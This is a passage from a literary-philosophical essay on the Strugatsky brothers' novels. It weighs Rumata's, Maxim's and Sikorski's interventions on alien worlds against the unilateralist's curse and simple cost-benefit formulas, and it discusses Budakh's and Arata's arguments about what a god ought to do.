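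The figure of 1 per cent is invented, but it is not far from the Institute's record. Three known sprinters among 250 agents would be 1.2 per cent, though the comparison is rough because the total number of agents who have served is unknown.

The assumption of independence matters more. The agents share their training and theory, so their mistakes may tend to coincide. In an extreme case, there would be a 1 per cent chance that all 250 lost patience together, and otherwise none would. The chance of any intervention would then be only 1 per cent, the same as the chance that a given agent acts. However, Orlovsky, Rosenblum and Tafnat broke the rules in different countries and in different ways, which looks more like independent failure.

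Unlike the Institute's agents, those in the original model are all considering the same step, and they make an honest error of judgement. Orlovsky was watching people being tortured and probably made no estimate at all. The formula also works for a loss of self-control, provided that the Institute wants no open intervention anywhere on the planet. But the remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose depends on agents still being able to think about whether to act.

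Under the principle of conformity, anyone who could act alone should become more reluctant to do so, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. People can do this by pooling their information, giving weight to the fact that others disagree, or deferring to the group even when they remain unconvinced. A person who cannot consult the others can still ask what follows if he is the most optimistic of them, since his decision makes a difference only when everyone else has decided against acting.

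In one version of their model, an initiative is as likely to be good as bad, and people's estimates of its value contain random errors about as large as the typical value. A person on his own should act whenever his estimate is above zero. With two people, each should act only if his estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations of the error above zero, and with four the threshold is 1. So each person has to be more cautious as the group grows, even if everyone in it is just as competent.

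For most of the story, Rumata follows this advice rather well. He puts his case about Reba to Kondor and Pashka, convinces neither, and does not act on it. He believes that he alone on the planet can see what is coming, which on this account is a reason to doubt his own judgement.

Yet Rumata is right about the danger. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the original paper, makes this kind of objection and notes that that paper concedes the historical record does not support its principle. If a lone intervention would do good, having many independent agents is an advantage, because one of them will probably carry it out. The Institute's large number of agents is therefore a curse only if intervening is a mistake. But Rumata's case is weaker than it looks, because he has identified the problem without finding a solution. When Kondor says that Rumata has no constructive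 proposal to make, Rumata agrees, and adds only that he finds it very hard to control himself.

### How Rumata comes to resemble Rumata

His self-control is already strained in the novel's opening chapter. When the two Greys of the patrol ride up, he longs to take out the day's hatred on them but talks himself out of it. "Let us remain humane, forgive everyone, and be calm like the gods", he thinks, in the translation that thrak quotes. He is being sarcastic, but he does restrain himself.

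In the port, thieves take Rumata's purse and dagger and cut the gold ornaments off his trousers. Two Greys see him searching his pockets and laugh. A historian from Earth would not mind, but for a moment Rumata feels the outrage of the nobleman he is impersonating. He rushes at them with his fist raised, and they see his face and run. He realises that he would have butchered them if they had stayed. This frightens him as much as his first bout of malaria did, when he had never been ill before and learned that something in his own body could go wrong.

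His contempt also grows. He thinks of two drunken courtiers as protoplasm that only eats and breeds. He feels much the same about ordinary people, even though the Institute is trying to improve their future. He reflects that his servants, even if settled in the best houses on Earth, would still spend the evening in the kitchen playing cards and laughing at a neighbour whose wife beats him. He catches himself asking whether these are people at all. He thinks the agents may never have loved humanity, only other communards like themselves. He is ashamed when he remembers the individuals he admires on the planet, but the shame does not help him.

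Rumata then decides to seduce Dona Okana, Reba's mistress, for what she may know. Before he leaves home, he realizes that she is doomed if Reba finds out, but he goes anyway. In her bedroom he is overcome by disgust and runs away. He tells himself that he is not an animal, and imagines the Institute answering that he must become one if the Experiment requires it. His retreat comes too late to help her, and Reba has her arrested as a spy that same night.

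After hearing the news, Rumata goes drinking with Baron Pampa. At first he takes his tablets and notes the positions of the patrols, as an agent should. Later he feels a disgusting joy at being free of everything human and of any duty to the Experiment. He knows exactly who is to blame and wants to slash, burn and throw people from the palace steps onto the pikes of the crowd. This is very close to what he does at the end, though Kira is still alive and unharmed.

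### Kira, the palace and the strawberries

Kira is eighteen, the daughter of a court clerk who copies denunciations on paper stained with blood. Her brother is a sergeant in the Greys. She has run away from them and asks Rumata to take her in, as an unpaid servant if necessary. When he is with her, he takes off the circlet, hides it under a book, and tells her it is the eye of God. He describes Earth as a wonderful country beyond the sea and the mountains. She believes him, though almost nobody else in Arkanar would.

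On the night of the drinking, Rumata bursts into Kira's room and sees himself through her horrified eyes as a filthy aristocratic brute. In the morning she says she had a bad dream. He could let her believe that, but he feels a wall of lies going up between them, so he tells her it was not a dream. Kira, the only person in Arkanar who forgives him for anything he has really done, pities him and fetches brine for his hangover.

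Ponomareva sees Kira as embodying Rumata's hope that reason will win and his belief that his work is worth doing. Kira is also one of the people who prove him wrong whenever he doubts that the locals are human. When she dies, he loses the woman he loves and his best reason for patience.

Crossbow bolts hit Kira while the soldiers are still breaking down the door. Rumata picks up his swords, goes down to the hall and waits for the door to fall. The chapter ends there, and in the epilogue Pashka tells Anka what happened next. To stop Rumata from interfering openly, Earth sent an airship to drop gas that put the whole city to sleep. When the agents went in to fetch him, the bodies showed them which way he had gone.

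Back on Earth, Anton comes out of the trees to join his two friends. Anka sees red on his fingers and takes it for blood, but it is strawberry juice. This recalls the prologue, where the two of them picked blood-red strawberries on the way to the forbidden road and he ate them from her stained palm. On Earth, red hands mean only that somebody has been picking fruit, but Anka's mistake shows that she can no longer see Anton's hands that way.

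### Condemned, excused or understood

The case against him is strong. By his own formula, hardly any of the soldiers he killed were to blame. For six years he refused to kill to save hundreds of scholars, and then he killed for one woman who was already dead. No one in the epilogue suggests that Arkanar is better off.

Ponomareva accepts most of this. She calls the massacre a desperate act of revenge by a man who, maddened by grief and powerlessness, could not master the beast in himself. He was not punishing the city as a god or trying, like Tafnat, to impose a golden age. But she also thinks nobody could have resolved his position, because action and inaction were equally criminal. She calls this "omnipotent powerlessness", because Rumata can remove almost any particular evil in Arkanar, at least for a time, but cannot change the people who live there.

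She compares him with Don Quixote, who also gives himself a grand name and rides out on a worthless horse to put the world right. In her account of the Russian tradition, such a figure may act from love of good or from hatred of evil, and Rumata does both. He rescues scholars but constantly thinks about punishing their persecutors. Although he protects passers-by from Pampa's sword, the gold he gives the rebel leader Arata will cause far more deaths. She concludes that the real battle is against the evil in one's own soul, and Rumata himself comes to see that the Experiment is being performed on him.

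Her reading explains well why the attack on the palace is such a defeat, but it goes too far in treating the whole enterprise as doomed. Albanese comes close to the same view, finding that the brothers seem to deny any real possibility of influencing history. Rumata is powerless to change the kingdom, but he can still help people in it. Budakh gets across the border, and Bagir and the alchemist are alive because Rumata was there.

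Ponomareva also puts rather little blame on Rumata's employers by placing the struggle inside him. Historians on Earth could watch him through the circlet for much of this time. Kondor told him to go home if he was too weak, but left the choice to him. Rumata could see in Kondor's eyes a readiness to send him back for treatment, so he had good reason to hide how bad things had become.

The Strugatskys do not excuse him, but they seem much more interested in understanding him than in judging him. They leave out the killing, which could have made him look heroic or monstrous, and show the friends who have to live with him afterwards. According to Ponomareva, he has become a stranger to them too.

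## What should a god do? The arguments of Budakh and Arata

Shortly before Rumata attacks the palace, two people tell him what they would want from someone with his power. Budakh, a physician Rumata has just got out of prison, discusses the question over dinner as a theological puzzle. Arata, a rebel leader, wants weapons at once. These conversations are the closest thing in the novel to a hearing for the people Earth is trying to help.

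The conversations take place in chapters 8 and 9 of the novel. Olena Bormashenko's 2014 translation is the best English text for them, since the only earlier version was translated from German and was, according to Penguin Random House, full of errors.

### Dinner with Budakh

On the afternoon after the coup, Budakh, washed and shaved, eats salad and pancakes with jam. Rumata stands at the window, unable to eat, and quickly sits down when carts piled with corpses go by. Kira listens with her cheek on her fist.

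Budakh has good reason to hate the powerful. When he was in prison, Reba ordered him to make a slow-acting poison, and Budakh laughed when Reba threatened him with torture. Reba then sent for about ten children from the street, none older than ten, and said he would test every herb in Budakh's bag on them until he found the right one. Budakh says he would gladly kill such a man, even though he himself is a physician.

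Budakh has no wish to change the society that gave Reba his chance. He thinks people, unlike horses, dogs and mice, can get used to anything. This patience keeps good people alive, but it also turns them into cattle. Rumata asks why scholars are so passive, and why they keep the pursuit of knowledge apart from the struggle against evil. Gerhard, citing pages 205–206 of the 2014 edition, thinks the Strugatskys were telling their own readers, the Soviet intelligentsia, to fight back. Budakh is merely amused. He says that Don Gug, a duke's valet, asked him the same questions. Don Gug is Pashka, another agent from Earth.

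Budakh replies that people do not agree on what evil is. A drought ruins the farmer but enriches the grain merchant. He says nobody can reduce the amount of evil in the world, because a man who improves his own lot makes someone else's worse. He believes the common people will always admire their oppressors and hate their liberator, since any slave can imagine being the master but few can imagine being a liberator who wants nothing for himself. He even admires Arkanar's hierarchy, with peasants at the bottom and a king at the top, and compares it to the cone that grain forms when poured from a sack.

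Rumata then asks what advice Budakh would give God so that Budakh could call the world good. Budakh enjoys the question, unaware that Rumata could carry out some of his answers.

### The proposals and the replies

Budakh makes seven proposals, and Rumata answers each on God's behalf.

1. Give people enough bread, meat and wine, and clothes and shelter, and everything that divides them will disappear along with need. Rumata replies that the strong will take these gifts from the weak, who will be as poor as before.
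2. Then make the cruel rulers see reason. Rumata says that their cruelty is their strength. Without it they would lose power, and other cruel men would replace them.
3. Punish the cruel, so that the strong lose the desire to be cruel. Rumata replies that people are born weak and become strong when nobody stronger is around. If God punishes the cruel among the strong, the strongest of the weak will take their place and be just as cruel. He would end up having to punish everyone, and he does not want to.
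4. Arrange things so that people have everything and do not take it from one another. Then, Rumata says, they will forget how to work, lose their taste for life and become God's domestic animals, which he will have to feed and clothe for ever.
5. Give it to them little by little, not all at once. Rumata says that little by little people will take everything they need by themselves.
6. Make people love work and knowledge more than anything, so that these become the only meaning of their lives. Rumata says that he could do this, but that it would deprive mankind of its history. "Should we exchange one mankind for another?" he asks. It would be the same as wiping out this one and creating a new one.
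7. Then wipe us out and create us again in a more perfect form or, better still, "leave us be and let us go our own way". Rumata says slowly that his heart is full of pity and that he cannot do it.

The quotations come from Bormashenko's text, as quoted by the Polish pastor Bogumil Jarmulak in *Let us Fix the World* (Theopolis Institute, 2021). Jarmulak reads the dialogue as a warning to people who think they could run the world better than God. But he leaves out Rumata's answer to Budakh's final request, which makes the scene look more resigned than it is. Rumata neither remakes the people of Arkanar nor leaves them alone. The blogger Smus singles out a related question from the novel, whether a god has the right to any feeling other than pity. Pity stops Rumata from destroying or deserting these people, but it is no guide to what he should do instead. Kira, who has begun to suspect that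 he is more than a nobleman, looks at him with horror and hope.

### Who would take the bread?

The argument that the strong will seize the gift depends on what the gift is. A baron cannot take a villager's immunity to a disease the way he can take a sack of flour. A well in every village is also harder to control than a granary in the capital. A helper who could foresee what each baron would try to seize could choose his gifts accordingly. He would still have to account for barons who destroy what they cannot use, because hungry people are easier to rule, but he could foresee that too.

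Rumata's claim that rulers need cruelty describes Arkanar fairly well, but it cannot be true of power in general, because he comes from a planet governed by teachers, doctors and scientists. He could answer that Earth took centuries to build institutions in which decent people can stay in office, and that a change of heart in one king would not create them. So his reply defeats Budakh's proposal as worded, but not every attempt to change how Arkanar chooses and restrains its rulers.

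In his third reply, Rumata misses the point of the proposal. Budakh wants to punish some people so that others will be deterred, whereas Rumata answers as if punishment only removed the people punished. Suppose that a strong man gains G by robbing the weak, and that with probability q he receives a punishment that costs him L. Robbery pays only if

G > qL.

To deter robbery, a king who catches one robber in ten has to make the punishment at least ten times as heavy as the gain, while a god who catches them all needs a punishment only as heavy as the gain. New strong men would keep appearing, but they would have no reason to rob anyone, so the god would seldom have to punish them. Some people are cruel for pleasure or in a rage and would not weigh the punishment against the gain, but most of the cruelty Rumata is talking about is a way of getting and keeping power.

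The replacement argument is therefore weak against a god but much stronger against Rumata, who sees very few of the crimes in the kingdom and cannot tell who would follow Reba. Even Don Kondor, who had told Rumata to think in centuries, abandons it in Reba's case. When the agents meet after the coup, he says that Rumata should have killed Reba, kidnapped him or had him exiled, instead of consulting two fools who understood nothing. Rumata has just told him that the Order will slaughter Reba within six months and remain in power without him. They may both be right, because Reba is replaceable now that an army of monks holds the city, but may not have been a year earlier, when the Order still needed him to let it in.

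### Kept animals

A god who deterred every robbery would have to watch everyone forever, and the peace would end when he left. Budakh therefore makes a fourth proposal, and Rumata objects that it would make people dependent on the god.

In part of his reply, Rumata predicts that people who get everything for nothing will stop working and become like livestock. His own planet is evidence against this. Earth has ended need and physical labour, yet its citizens volunteer to live among lice and executioners on other worlds, even if some of them may be bored. So plenty alone does not ruin people. It matters more that they would depend on Rumata to provide it, whereas the people of Earth produce what they have and know how to keep producing it.

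That kind of dependence would exist even if nobody became lazy. Whoever can stop supplying bread can set conditions for it, and people who have never fed themselves cannot refuse. A wiser helper would not remove the problem and might make it worse, because people would have less reason to think a question through when they could ask someone with better judgement.

A helper could try to avoid creating dependence by teaching people to produce what they need and then leaving. But once he left, nobody would protect them from the barons, who could seize what they made. Rumata's replies are therefore stronger together than separately, because a helper creates dependence if he stays and exposes people to theft if he leaves. Still, a helper with perfect foresight would know when, if ever, people could defend what they had, and he could leave then, so the replies rule out only help that never ends.

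### One mankind for another

Budakh's sixth proposal is the only one that Rumata admits would work. He remembers that Earth had meant to try something like it, using mass hypnosis from emitters on three satellites above the equator, which the planners called "positive remoralization". He therefore doesn't object on grounds of feasibility.

His objection would hold however wise the helper became. Even if Rumata could foresee every effect of the satellites, and every effect was good, the people of Arkanar would still love knowledge only because somebody had made them love it. Rumata's foresight would not make that love any more their own.

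But it is an exaggeration to equate this with wiping mankind out. Nobody would die, and even people whose passions changed greatly would keep their memories, families and trades. People also shape what others love, as Earth's Teachers do professionally, and nobody calls that destruction. A pupil, however, can argue with his teacher, disappoint him and grow up to reject what he taught, while people changed by a satellite would have nobody to argue with. People who come to value knowledge through their own experience also have some idea why they value it, and they can change their minds.

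This is a good reason not to switch on the emitters, but how much suffering should it outweigh? While Budakh is thinking it over, the corpse carts begin to creak again outside. Later generations may be proud that Arkanar freed itself, but the people in the carts are already dead. Rumata knows this. Walking through the city that morning, he imagined a textbook account of the coup for schoolchildren in a future communist republic of Arkanar, and wanted to ask them whether they knew how the burning bodies had smelled. He never explains why those children's history should count for more than the lives of the people being killed now.

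Budakh is not the best judge of the plan either, because he already loves work and knowledge above everything else. The plan would change him little and make his neighbours more like him.

### Arata asks for lightning

When Rumata goes up to his study to rest, he finds a monk sitting in his chair. It is Arata, who has come into the city on the Order's own ships. He says his injuries do not stand out in the Order because half its officers are mad or maimed.

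He got most of these injuries in revolts that failed. The brand on his forehead is from a rising of 3,000 enslaved shipbuilders, who fought their way across a city and met armoured infantry at its edge. He lost an eye when 5,000 of the emperor's guards cut a peasant army of 20,000 in two. His hump dates from a war in which 400,000 starving people besieged a duke. The duke offered them a pardon, freedom and cheaper drink. When Arata begged them not to believe the duke, their own leaders had Arata beaten with iron rods and thrown into a cesspit. As a young man he had seized a pirate fleet and tried to found a free republic at sea, but the attempt ended in drunken slaughter. He then still "believed that freedom alone would be enough to turn a slave into a god", in a passage that Theopolis Institute quotes.

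Rumata once saved Arata's life with a helicopter and afterwards told him the truth about where he came from, pointing out the Sun, a faint star in the night sky. Arata concluded that the priests he hates were right that all-powerful, all-good gods live beyond the sky. He therefore knows that Rumata has enormous power but doesn't realize that it has limits. Ever since, he has asked Rumata to give him that power.

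Arata's latest army has just broken up because the peasants are dividing the land and refuse to march south. He expects the people of Arkanar to come out with axes against the Order within a year, and he wants to lead them so that they kill the right people and not one another. Rumata offers him money, which he accepts, but he also wants lightning to break down fortress walls. He would burn the lords and their descendants to the twelfth generation, together with their armies and everyone who supports them. When only freed slaves are left and there is peace, he will give the lightning back.

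Arata's plan is monstrous, but his case for help does not depend on it. He argues that people will rebel whether or not Rumata approves, and that many will die attacking stone walls with farm tools while Rumata, who could knock the walls down, watches. Arata also points out that he did not invite Rumata, and asks whether the gods are just amusing themselves. Rumata then thinks the words of the title, that it is hard to be a god.

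Rumata gives Arata only one reason aloud for refusing him the lightning, and considers it trivial beside the main one. If Arata dies, the lightning may pass to less scrupulous people. Arata then asks Rumata instead to lend his "iron bird" (a helicopter), or at least to draw his swords and lead the rebels himself. The reason Rumata gave hardly applies to these requests, because an agent could fly the helicopter and Rumata could take his swords home.

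Rumata keeps his main reason to himself. He thinks Arata might win and the people might put him on the throne. Arata would be a good and wise king, and out of kindness he would give land to the men who had fought for him. But the land would be no use to them without serfs to work it, so the rebels would become the new counts and barons. Rumata thinks this has happened before, on Earth and on this planet.

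This is the replacement argument again with an economic cause added, and its weak step is the one about serfs. A man with a few fields can work them himself, and Arata's peasants have apparently left the war to do just that. They are threatened instead by the duke they did not finish off. He is gathering his forces and will soon hang them along the road, which lightning might have prevented.

Rumata assumes that Arata does not yet know how hopeless his cause is, though Arata has just said that his victories turn into defeats, that his comrades become his enemies and that the most loyal betray him. Arata could have followed the argument, and might have replied that he would keep the land in common, or that a few generations without barons would be worth having. Instead of making it, Rumata tells him, "I see farther than you," on the same day that he has been reproaching himself for failing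 to notice that the monks had begun to carry swords.

### The harm in hoping

"You shouldn't have come down from the sky," Arata tells Rumata (p. 217 of the 2015 Gollancz edition). Bhatia's review in Strange Horizons opens with this line. Rumata protests that the agents harm nobody. Arata answers that they give people groundless hopes, and says he means himself. He used to fight every battle as if it were his last. Now that he feels Rumata's strength behind him, he notices he is saving himself for later battles, which he expects to be decisive because Rumata will join in.

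Hoping for Rumata's help can hurt Arata's chances even if he reasons well, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Arata has a 30 per cent chance of success if he risks everything today, a 90 per cent chance in a later battle with Rumata's help, and no chance if he waits and gets no help. If he thinks there is an even chance of getting that help, he puts his chance of success from waiting at 45 per cent, so it is reasonable for him to wait. But Rumata has already decided not to help, so Arata gives up a 30 per cent chance for nothing.

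Arata has been saved by a helicopter and keeps receiving gold, so he has good reason to think that Rumata's next refusal may not be final. Rumata could say that he has refused clearly and often, and Arata complains of having heard it twenty times. As he leaves, Arata says that he has finally caught up with Waga the Wheel, an old comrade who had turned bandit. Waga often helped him, for his own reasons, until Waga's men betrayed Arata to Reba, who tore out Arata's fingernails. Half a friend, Arata says, is always half an enemy. Then he asks whether the gold is in the usual place, and Rumata says that it is.

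### Weapons refused, scholars rescued

Rumata cannot refuse Arata on the ground that Arkanar should have its own history, because he is trying to affect that history himself by smuggling scholars to safety. In the monologue Gerhard quotes, he thinks of them as people without whom there can be no future.

Rumata could distinguish between preserving what Arkanar has and importing something new. Arkanar produced its own astronomers and doctors, so an agent who keeps one alive adds nothing new. But nobody there could have made or resisted the lightning Arata asks for. This seems to me the best principle he has, and it also explains why the Institute lets him hide a physician but not hand over a medicine.

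But he does not keep to it. The gold he gives Arata was made in a synthesizer from Earth, so it is an import too, and Arata will spend it on a war. Rumata even encourages revolt. On the morning after the coup, a lame blacksmith asks him whether ordinary people will be able to adapt to the Order. Rumata replies that the city has about ten thousand men as poor as the blacksmith, and tells him to think about it. He believes that ten thousand angry blacksmiths could crush anyone they liked. Yet later that day he refuses to arm Arata, the one man who might have led them.

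Affection explains Rumata's conduct better than any principle. In another passage that Gerhard quotes, he feels like "a brother helping a brother" rather than a god protecting the scholars. He recognises himself in them. He also admires Arata and often dreams of being him, but he does not trust the people Arata leads. It is still reasonable to treat the two kinds of help differently, because a mistaken rescue usually harms few people, while a mistaken gift of lightning could burn a country. This justifies Rumata's refusal to give Arata the lightning, but not his financing of a rebellion that he expects to fail.

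### The man who asks to be left alone

One objection to the dinner scene is that the Strugatskys make a victim argue for his own abandonment. Budakh was in a torture prison that morning, and by the end of dinner he is asking God to let his people go their own way, a conclusion that suits anyone who has decided not to help them. Rumata both answers as God and judges the proposals, so he can reject each one in a sentence without having to prove anything.

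Rumata's fifth reply is the worst. When Budakh suggests giving help gradually, Rumata says people will gradually get what they need without it. Even if that is true, he ignores how long it will take. Suppose hunger and terror kill 10,000 people a year, and Arkanar would need 500 years to end them on its own. Help that shortened this by a tenth would save half a million lives without turning anyone into a kept animal. Gradual help is also the Institute's policy, so Rumata's reply implies that his own job is unnecessary.

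The best reply to the charge of abandonment is that Budakh does not speak for all the victims, and that Rumata does not do what Budakh asks. Budakh says that people can get used to anything, and he has got used to his own suffering. Arata has suffered more and has not got used to it, and the Strugatskys put his demand for help in the next chapter. He too tells Rumata to go back to the sky, but only if Rumata will not join the fight. Neither man wants what Rumata offers, a little help from someone who will not say how much more he could do.

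The plot provides better evidence against gradual help than anything Rumata tells Budakh. When Rumata meets Kondor after the coup, he says that twenty years of work in the empire have gone to waste. The agents had tried patient, limited help, and the Order undid it in a night. But this is a single disaster, and the agents had orders not to prevent it. It shows that small gains are easy to destroy, not that they are worthless. Budakh, himself one of those gains, is asleep in the corner during the meeting because the agents have slipped a sedative into his drink so that they can talk freely. They are about to send him to safety without having asked him what he wants.

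## What happens when Earth acts: three test cases

Budakh and Arata discussed help that Earth had mostly decided not to give. In three of the Strugatskys' other novels, people from Earth do intervene, and the locals have to live with the results.

### Gifts for a prison camp

In "Escape Attempt", the intervention begins as a holiday. The linguist Vadim and a starship pilot, also called Anton, are about to go hunting when a stranger, Saul Repnin, asks them to take him to an unexplored planet instead. He says he is a historian of the twentieth century. They land in deep snow and name the planet Saula after him.

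The travellers then find several adolescents frozen to death and assume there has been a recent catastrophe, according to the *Escape Attempt* page on TV Tropes, a fan-run wiki. Earth's rules forbid them to contact an unknown civilization without permission, but they ignore the rules because they think there are survivors who need help at once.

They have found a prison camp. The Wanderers, the hidden supercivilization, have left an endless stream of driverless machines rolling along a highway. The local ruler wants to learn how to use them, so his guards, who have fur coats and spears, make half-naked prisoners press and pull whatever they can reach on the machines. The prisoners often die doing this.

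Anton and Vadim bring food and warm clothes to the camp, and the prisoners fight over them. The two travellers respond as they would to an earthquake, where parcels help because people have lost their coats. But these prisoners are cold because the men in charge run the camp without caring whether they freeze, and somebody stronger can take any coat they are given.

Saul recognizes the camp for what it is because he escaped from a Nazi one and somehow got from the 1940s into the future. (In the brothers' drafts, he had escaped from a Soviet camp.) He knows how guards think, so he isn't surprised by the answers when Vadim and Anton question Hajra, a captured guard. Hajra considers the prisoners criminals, some because they wanted strange things.

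Saul sees Hajra as the real obstacle. He tells his companions that communism has to be won from this ordinary, simple lad by fighting him when he has a spear, then a musket, then a submachine gun. The hardest part, he says, will begin when Hajra drops the gun and grovels, because somebody will then have to pick him up and turn him into a free man, which no visitor can do in a week with a hold full of supplies.

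But Saul cannot stand by either. He takes a powerful weapon from the ship and fires into the convoy. Wrecked machines pile up on the highway until those behind push through and the stream continues as before. The machines do not cause the cruelty, since the ruler could put his prisoners to other deadly work if the highway were empty.

Anton decides that they should leave and report to Earth. When they get home, Saul disappears, leaving a note saying he is going back to his own time. He returns to the war with a guard's gun and dies in a firefight soon afterwards. Like his attack on the convoy, this fight does not change history, but this time he is fighting his own enemies beside his own people, and he knows what he is fighting for.

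The visitors to Saula fail because they do not understand who controls the place, which is the kind of thing the Institute's undercover observers exist to find out. Secrecy cannot explain the failure, since the visitors wear no disguises. A supporter of the Progressors could therefore use this novel to argue for patient, professional work in disguise, which "The Inhabited Island" tests.

### The towers on Saraksh

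"The Inhabited Island" first appeared in a magazine, and the censor demanded a great many changes before it came out as a book in 1971. One change replaced the Russian names of the two main characters from Earth with German ones. When the brothers restored the text in the 1990s, they kept the German names, which readers already knew from the later novels.

Maxim Kammerer is a twenty-year-old amateur space explorer whose relatives don't take his exploring seriously. He lands on Saraksh, a planet with roughly the technology of mid-twentieth-century Earth and the ruins of a recent nuclear war. The locals mistake his ship for an automatic weapon left over from the war and blow it up. At first he thinks of himself as a Robinson Crusoe among friendly natives, and he expects Earth to come for him soon.

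He has arrived in a dictatorship whose rulers call themselves the Unknown Fathers. The country is full of towers that broadcast a signal that acts on the brain, though the government says they are a defence against missiles. A weak signal runs all the time and dulls people's critical judgement, so they believe the propaganda. Twice a day the towers send a much stronger one, and for some minutes most of the population shouts, sings and weeps with love for the Fathers. This relieves the strain of believing things that people can see are untrue.

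The signal does not work on a small minority. The strong broadcasts give them terrible headaches instead, and the government calls them degenerates and hunts them down. As Taran points out, the soldiers who guard the regime judge a man by whether he sings patriotic songs or writhes in pain during a strong broadcast. The Fathers must belong to this minority too, because rulers who believed their own propaganda could not run the system. The only people who can think clearly are therefore the rulers and the outlaws who want to overthrow them.

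Maxim is immune to both effects, so he takes a long time to discover them. He joins the guards because a new friend, the corporal Gai Gaal, tells him they protect the people. When an officer orders him to shoot some captured degenerates, one of them a woman, he refuses, and the officer shoots him and leaves him for dead. He recovers, joins the underground and helps to blow up a tower. He learns what the towers are for only later, in a labour camp, from an older prisoner who is one of the movement's leaders.

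The leaders have kept the truth from most of their own followers, who think the towers exist only to torment degenerates. Many of these leaders hope to capture the system rather than destroy it, and to use it for their own programmes, some of which are quite humane.

### Two plans dropped and one carried out

Maxim decides to get rid of the signal altogether. He first tries to raise an army among the mutants who live in the radioactive south. They refuse because almost any outcome of his war would destroy what is left of their society, and he drops the plan once he understands this. He then considers the Island Empire, a naval power overseas, but drops that plan too when he finds evidence in a stranded submarine that its crews routinely massacre civilians.

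FantLab reproduces the American science fiction writer Theodore Sturgeon's introduction to the 1977 translation, in which he writes that Maxim makes horrible blunders and some laughable ones, and that events cure him of his naivety without touching his compassion. This is true of the first two plans, since each time Maxim learns something terrible and changes course, but he does not get the chance with the third.

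The state prosecutor, a Father nicknamed Smarty, realizes that the broadcasts don't affect Maxim. A field that causes crushing depression surrounds the Centre from which the Fathers run the towers, so nobody born on the planet can get in. Smarty wants Maxim to seize the Centre for him, so that he can disable his rivals and make the whole country worship him. Maxim pretends to cooperate, enters the Centre and blows it up.

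Rudolf Sikorski, another man from Earth, then stops Maxim's car. Sikorski is a Progressor who has risen to become one of the Fathers, and the locals call him the Wanderer (he has no connection to the supercivilization called the Wanderers). His disguise is so good that Maxim takes him for the most dangerous of the tyrants and is ready to kill him, until Sikorski swears at him in German and Maxim realizes that he is from Earth.

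Maxim and Sikorski might have met at the beginning. Sikorski had heard about a strange patient and sent an agent to fetch him, but the agent was a degenerate, and the strong broadcast struck him down on the way. Maxim wandered off into the city. He could not then ask Sikorski, the one person who knew what would happen if the signal stopped, because Sikorski was pretending to be his enemy. This is an extreme example of the unilateralist's curse, in which one person from Earth undoes the work of another without knowing he exists.

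### Sikorski's list

Sikorski asks whether Maxim has any idea what he has done. The country already has inflation and is on the edge of famine, he says, and nobody has built up reserves of grain or medicine. People who have lived under the signal for years will suffer withdrawal without it, and up to a fifth of cases will end in madness. Anarchy may follow. The Island Empire is preparing to invade, and Sikorski can no longer use the broadcast he had planned to stop its troops by making them depressed.

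He also says the planet needs twelve thousand doctors, machines for making protein, and, as a first step, the decontamination of a hundred million hectares of soil. He would like at least one agent inside the Empire's admiralty, but nobody from Earth has managed to survive there. Then he orders Maxim to go home.

Maxim refuses. He admits that he acted without knowing enough, and he is willing to do whatever work is necessary, whether fighting inflation or sinking submarines. But he says nobody will build another Centre while he is alive, even with the best intentions. He is glad that the people of the country can now decide what happens to them.

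Šindelář considers Maxim the clear moral victor. Professional Progressors come to Saraksh on a mission, whereas Maxim has lost his ship, expects no help from Earth and has to treat the planet as his home. Like any other inhabitant, he wants to make it a better place to live. Šindelář thinks Maxim's suffering has earned him the right to act on behalf of everyone there, and that the damage he does to the professionals' plans makes no difference in this context.

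It is hard to see how suffering could earn anyone that right. Maxim's wounds and his time in the camp entitle him to risk his own life, and perhaps to speak as one inhabitant among others, but not to risk the sanity of a fifth of the population. The wrecked plans matter too, because people will die if nobody stops the invasion. Šindelář's argument is stronger on what Maxim does next. Maxim could go home, but he stays and accepts a share of the danger he has created.

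### Ending the signal or keeping it for a good plan

Both men want the signal to end one day, or at least Sikorski never defends keeping it permanently. The withdrawal sickness on his list will come whenever the towers are shut off, so it is a reason for delay only if someone uses the time to make the sickness less harmful, for instance by weakening the signal gradually or finding a treatment.

Let W be the number of people in every hundred who would lose their sanity or their lives if the signal stopped today, and let V be the number if it stopped after careful preparation. Let C be the number whom the regime kills or ruins in each year that it goes on. Waiting T years in order to prepare is then worthwhile only if

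W − V > C × T.

W is up to 20, by Sikorski's own figure for madness. Suppose that preparation would bring this down to 5, and that the regime's camps, firing squads and wars destroy one person in a hundred every year. Sikorski would then have up to fifteen years to prepare. If they destroy three in a hundred, he would have up to five. Except for Sikorski's 20, these figures are invented, but five years is not long for someone who needs twelve thousand doctors and wants to clean up a hundred million hectares. While he prepares, the Fathers start a war with a neighbouring country, Honti, even though he is one of them, and Gai and many other convicts and soldiers die in it.

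The calculation also assumes that Sikorski will still control events when the time comes. Smarty was trying to seize the Centre, and some of the underground's leaders had the same idea. If someone like Smarty had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each year, the chance that nobody had done so after ten years would be only about 35 per cent. A good plan for using such a machine has to keep everyone else away from it, and Sikorski doesn't seem to have had a way to do that.

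The invasion is his best argument. If it would kill another 30% of the population and only his broadcast could prevent it, W rises to 50. He could then justify fifteen years of preparation, even under a regime that destroys 3% of the population every year. But he needs the transmitters only to stop the Empire's troops, so the invasion gives him no reason to keep making his own side love its rulers twice a day. He could answer that the Fathers would never let him separate the two uses. He may well be right, but then he can keep his defence only by helping to run a dictatorship.

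If Sikorski could have blown up the Centre, each day the signal continued was partly his decision. He comes from Earth, so the depression field should affect him no more than it affects Maxim, and he has had years to find the Centre. He did not build the towers, and they would work just as well without him, but that would excuse a junior official more than someone who could have stopped the signal.

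On this evidence Maxim was right to want the signal stopped, but Sikorski's criticism of how he did it is sound. The longer the signal runs, the more people the regime harms and the more likely someone worse is to get hold of the Centre, and delay would not avoid the harm that stopping it causes. But Maxim did not know this when he set off the bomb. He had not heard of withdrawal sickness and had no plan to feed anyone or defend the coast. Even though he was right about mind control, his decision will have been a catastrophe if the Empire lands and does on the mainland what its submarine crews do elsewhere.

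Maxim had one excuse for acting at once: Smarty had offered him a way into the Centre that he might never have again, and asking for a month to study the consequences would have made Smarty suspicious. Sikorski had time and knew far more, so he does not have that excuse. He could at least have told the underground that stopping the signal would make people ill.

### The Sorcerer on conscience

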